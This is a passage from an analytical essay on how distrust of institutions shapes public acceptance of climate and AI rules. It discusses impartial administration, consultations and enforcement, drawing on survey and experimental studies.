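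Regulations, such as efficiency standards for cars, were generally the most popular climate policies, and taxes the least. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) attributes this to the less visible costs of regulations. Most AI behaviour rules are similar, because they bind companies without charging people directly. Distrust may therefore reduce support for a chatbot rule less than for a fuel tax. It would probably matter more if the rule required people to hand over something themselves, such as an identity document to prove their age.

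### When people who want the policy still oppose it

Distrust also stops people from supporting policies that match their own values. *The contingent effects of environmental concern and ideology* (Davidovic, Harring and Jagers, 2019) reports that people who cared about the environment were less willing to pay environmental taxes in countries with corrupt, biased or ineffective public institutions. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* reports a similar result in Poland and Spain, where even people who believe in climate change don't support higher taxes on fossil fuels.

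Countries differ in many ways besides corruption, so Davidovic's *Public Attitudes Towards Environmental Taxation* also compared 135 regions within European countries. In well-governed regions, people who cared strongly about nature were more likely than others to support fossil fuel taxes, but in the worst-governed regions the two groups did not detectably differ. Good regional government did not raise support overall, because people who cared little about nature were, if anything, more opposed where officials were competent. This makes sense, since opponents have more to fear from a tax that the state can collect. Honest administration may win over only the people who already share a rule's aims.

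These are correlations, but an experiment had a similar result. In *Does corruption shape attitudes towards carbon taxes?*, Davidovic (2024) gave about 3,000 people each in Mexico and Sweden descriptions that suggested either high or low corruption. People given the high-corruption description became more negative about climate taxes, even if they were worried about the environment. Lower trust in politicians and institutions, or doubts about the tax itself, may explain the effect.

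An earlier study by Davidovic and Niklas Harring, covering 23 European countries, found that quality of government was more strongly related to support for climate taxes than to support for subsidies or bans. Trust in politicians and trust in other people both helped explain the link. Trust in other people matters because a tax seems pointless, and paying it foolish, if everyone else evades it.

This last doubt can make people want harsher rules. Harring found in *Reward or Punish?* that people in countries with poor public institutions tend to prefer coercive regulation to rewards, and suggests that they don't expect others to behave well without it. An AI law with heavy penalties could therefore be popular in a low-trust society even if few people there expect the state to enforce it properly. A convener could mistake that support for trust in the regulator.

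### Hearing every side as a sign of honesty

Participation might reduce these doubts if people take it as evidence of how an authority behaves. Dutch psychologists tested this with decisions about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, a technology few people understand well. Respondents learned whether the decision-makers had listened to interest groups, such as industry and environmental organisations, but did not take part themselves.

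Respondents trusted decision-makers more when different groups had an equal chance to speak than when the authorities decided alone or heard one type of group and not another. This trust made respondents more willing to accept the decision. In a third study, respondents' knowledge of the technology affected how much they wanted the general public to have a say.

So onlookers used the hearing to judge whether the decision-makers were trustworthy, as van den Bos and colleagues' theory would suggest. The comparison with one-sided hearings is a warning to governments that consult mainly technology companies. But the Netherlands has fairly strong institutions, and the same theory suggests that hearings would help less where people already know their officials are corrupt.

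The order in which people receive information may also affect acceptance. VoxDev, which publishes summaries of development research, describes an experiment with over 30,000 taxpayers in Honduras. Announcing anti-corruption reforms alone did little to improve people's view of the tax authority or their willingness to pay. Messages that addressed people's low expectations before describing the reforms increased both trust in tax officials and tax compliance. An organiser in a country with a history of fake consultations might likewise do better to begin by admitting that history.

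### Rothstein's case for impartial administration

In *Creating Political Legitimacy* (2009), the Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that scholars are wrong about the main source of legitimacy: governments gain or lose it mainly through how they exercise power, and much less through how people get to influence decisions. He considers impartiality most important, meaning that officials should apply the law without regard to bribes, connections or ethnic group.

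Rothstein reasons that many people never vote or attend a meeting, but nearly everyone deals with schools, hospitals, the police or the tax office. A biased official can also do more harm than a lost vote, by refusing someone treatment or jailing them unfairly. He was writing mainly about elections, but his argument applies even more strongly to citizens' assemblies, in which hardly anyone takes part.

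The climate research gives him some support, particularly because the correlation is stronger for trust in courts and officials than for trust in politicians. In a comparison of countries, Creutzig, Goetzke and colleagues (2023) also found that impartial government underpins equality, trust between people and effective climate policy. Such comparisons can't easily show which came first, since people who trust one another may also build better governments.

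Deliberative democrats, who think laws should rest on reasons people have been able to discuss and challenge, reply that impartial officials still need a rule to apply. Suppose a government uses an algorithm to look for benefit fraud. With a stricter setting, officials catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent people. They could apply a strict or a lenient setting equally to everyone, so they can't choose between the two on impartiality alone, and the people who might be accused have an obvious claim to be heard.

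The Dutch childcare benefits scandal offers some support to both sides. According to the OECD, an AI system led the government to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud and disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or a migrant background. Rothstein could fairly call this a failure of impartiality. A deliberative democrat could answer that officials who had to listen to the families might have discovered the bias sooner.

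*Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States* suggests that the two views are compatible. It surveyed the same people three times and found that both the quality of public services and the chance to have a say in them affected political trust. Having a say also reduced the damage from poor results. However, this was the kind of say a patient or parent might want in dealing with welfare institutions, which is closer to a right of appeal than to a seat in an assembly.

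Neither side has shown that its preferred remedy is enough. Rothstein's remedy is also slow, because a country can't make its courts and police honest in the few months a consultation takes.

### What people doubt about AI

The OECD's 2025 survey asked whether people were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve six things.

| Expected result | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
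| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were confident about none of them. People had more faith in AI's usefulness than in the government's conduct when using it, and they were least confident in the promise about data. This fits Rothstein's view that people's concern is whether the government acts impartially and honestly. However, up to a quarter of respondents were neutral or didn't know, so many of these opinions may not be firm.

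The OECD also compared how strongly other attitudes were linked to optimism about government AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest link, ahead of trust in the national government. Some people probably gave favourable answers to every question about the government, which would strengthen the link. Still, the result suggests that people's opinion of a government as a regulator predicts their optimism about its AI better than their general trust in it does. Someone who wants to know whether people will accept an AI law should ask them directly whether they expect the government to regulate well.

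Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when people learn about the risks. Their scenario experiment included 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read about tax administration, welfare claims and decisions on bail. In some versions human officials did the work, and in others AI helped and brought clear benefits. Further versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph on one risk:

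- The government might become unable to work without AI.
- People might be unable to challenge a decision effectively.
- Nobody might be able to see how the AI had reached its decision.

Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made them feel less in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 4.5 when they read only about AI's benefits, and to around 5.4 when the description mentioned any of the risks. Mentioning any of the risks also lowered trust below its level with human officials, despite the benefits. About two thirds of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

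The researchers call this danger "failure by success," in which AI works well at first and becomes widespread, and people then notice its drawbacks. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because respondents read about its faults but not those of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. Respondents also read about no remedies for AI's problems. A version in which people could appeal to a human would have tested whether such a safeguard restores trust.

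An honest briefing for a consultation has to explain these risks, and the British results suggest that participants could then leave trusting the government less than when they arrived, as the most active Ugandans did. But participants in Stanford's forums, who also discussed what rules might help, generally came away more positive about AI itself.

Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, reviewed surveys from different countries and found that legitimacy depends on several things, including transparency, accountability, performance and who benefits. They warn that superficial public involvement "risks backlash", which fits the Belgian experiment on ignored advice. They also note that the research relies heavily on Europe and North America and rarely distinguishes between trust in governments, companies, scientific bodies and AI systems.

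They leave to future research whether, as AI becomes a bigger political issue, people will stop judging its rules mainly by results and care more about who had a say in them. The answer bears on Rothstein's argument. If people do change in this way, evidence gathered while few had strong opinions about AI will understate the demand for participation.

### Can participation make up for weak enforcement?

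A simple calculation shows how the two might interact. Suppose a rule gives someone a benefit B if the authorities enforce it honestly and no benefit if they don't, and imposes a burden C on her either way. If she thinks the chance of honest enforcement is q, she should support the rule when qB is greater than C.

Let B be 10 and C be 4, again using invented numbers. A consultation improves the rule, so that B rises to 12:

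| Chance of honest enforcement | Value before consultation (qB) | Value after | Does she support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 9.6 | Yes, both times |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.6 | No, both times |
| 30%, rising to 40% | 3.0 | 4.8 | Only after the consultation |

In the first two rows, the same improvement is worth 1.6 to someone who trusts the enforcers and only 0.6 to someone who doesn't. The benefit of participation depends on good enforcement in this example, because a better rule has little value if nobody applies it. In the last row, she changes her mind because the consultation also makes her slightly more confident about enforcement, as equal hearings did in the Dutch carbon storage studies.

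The calculation leaves out any value she places on fair treatment for its own sake. It also makes AI rules look easier to accept than taxes, because C may be close to zero for someone who only uses a chatbot. She might then accept almost any reasonable rule, but she would have little reason to defend it if the company stopped following it.

The evidence gives little reason to think that participation can replace competent enforcement. Vietnam comes closest to an exception. Firms there that had been asked to comment were more willing to let safety auditors in, which made enforcement easier, but the factories still had to be inspected. Where officials are at least moderately honest, giving people a say and administering the rules well probably increase acceptance more together than either does alone, as the welfare surveys suggest. But if people expect officials to steal the money or misuse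 the data, a better-drafted rule won't remove their main objection.

A convener could let the public examine how a rule is enforced as well as how it is worded. A citizens' panel could ask an AI company for a way to check whether its model follows the rules, then meet again a year later to question independent auditors about the results. Distrustful people would then have something to judge besides the company's word. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by telling one group that a panel wrote a rule and another that a panel checked whether the company had followed it, then comparing how willing each group was to accept the rule.
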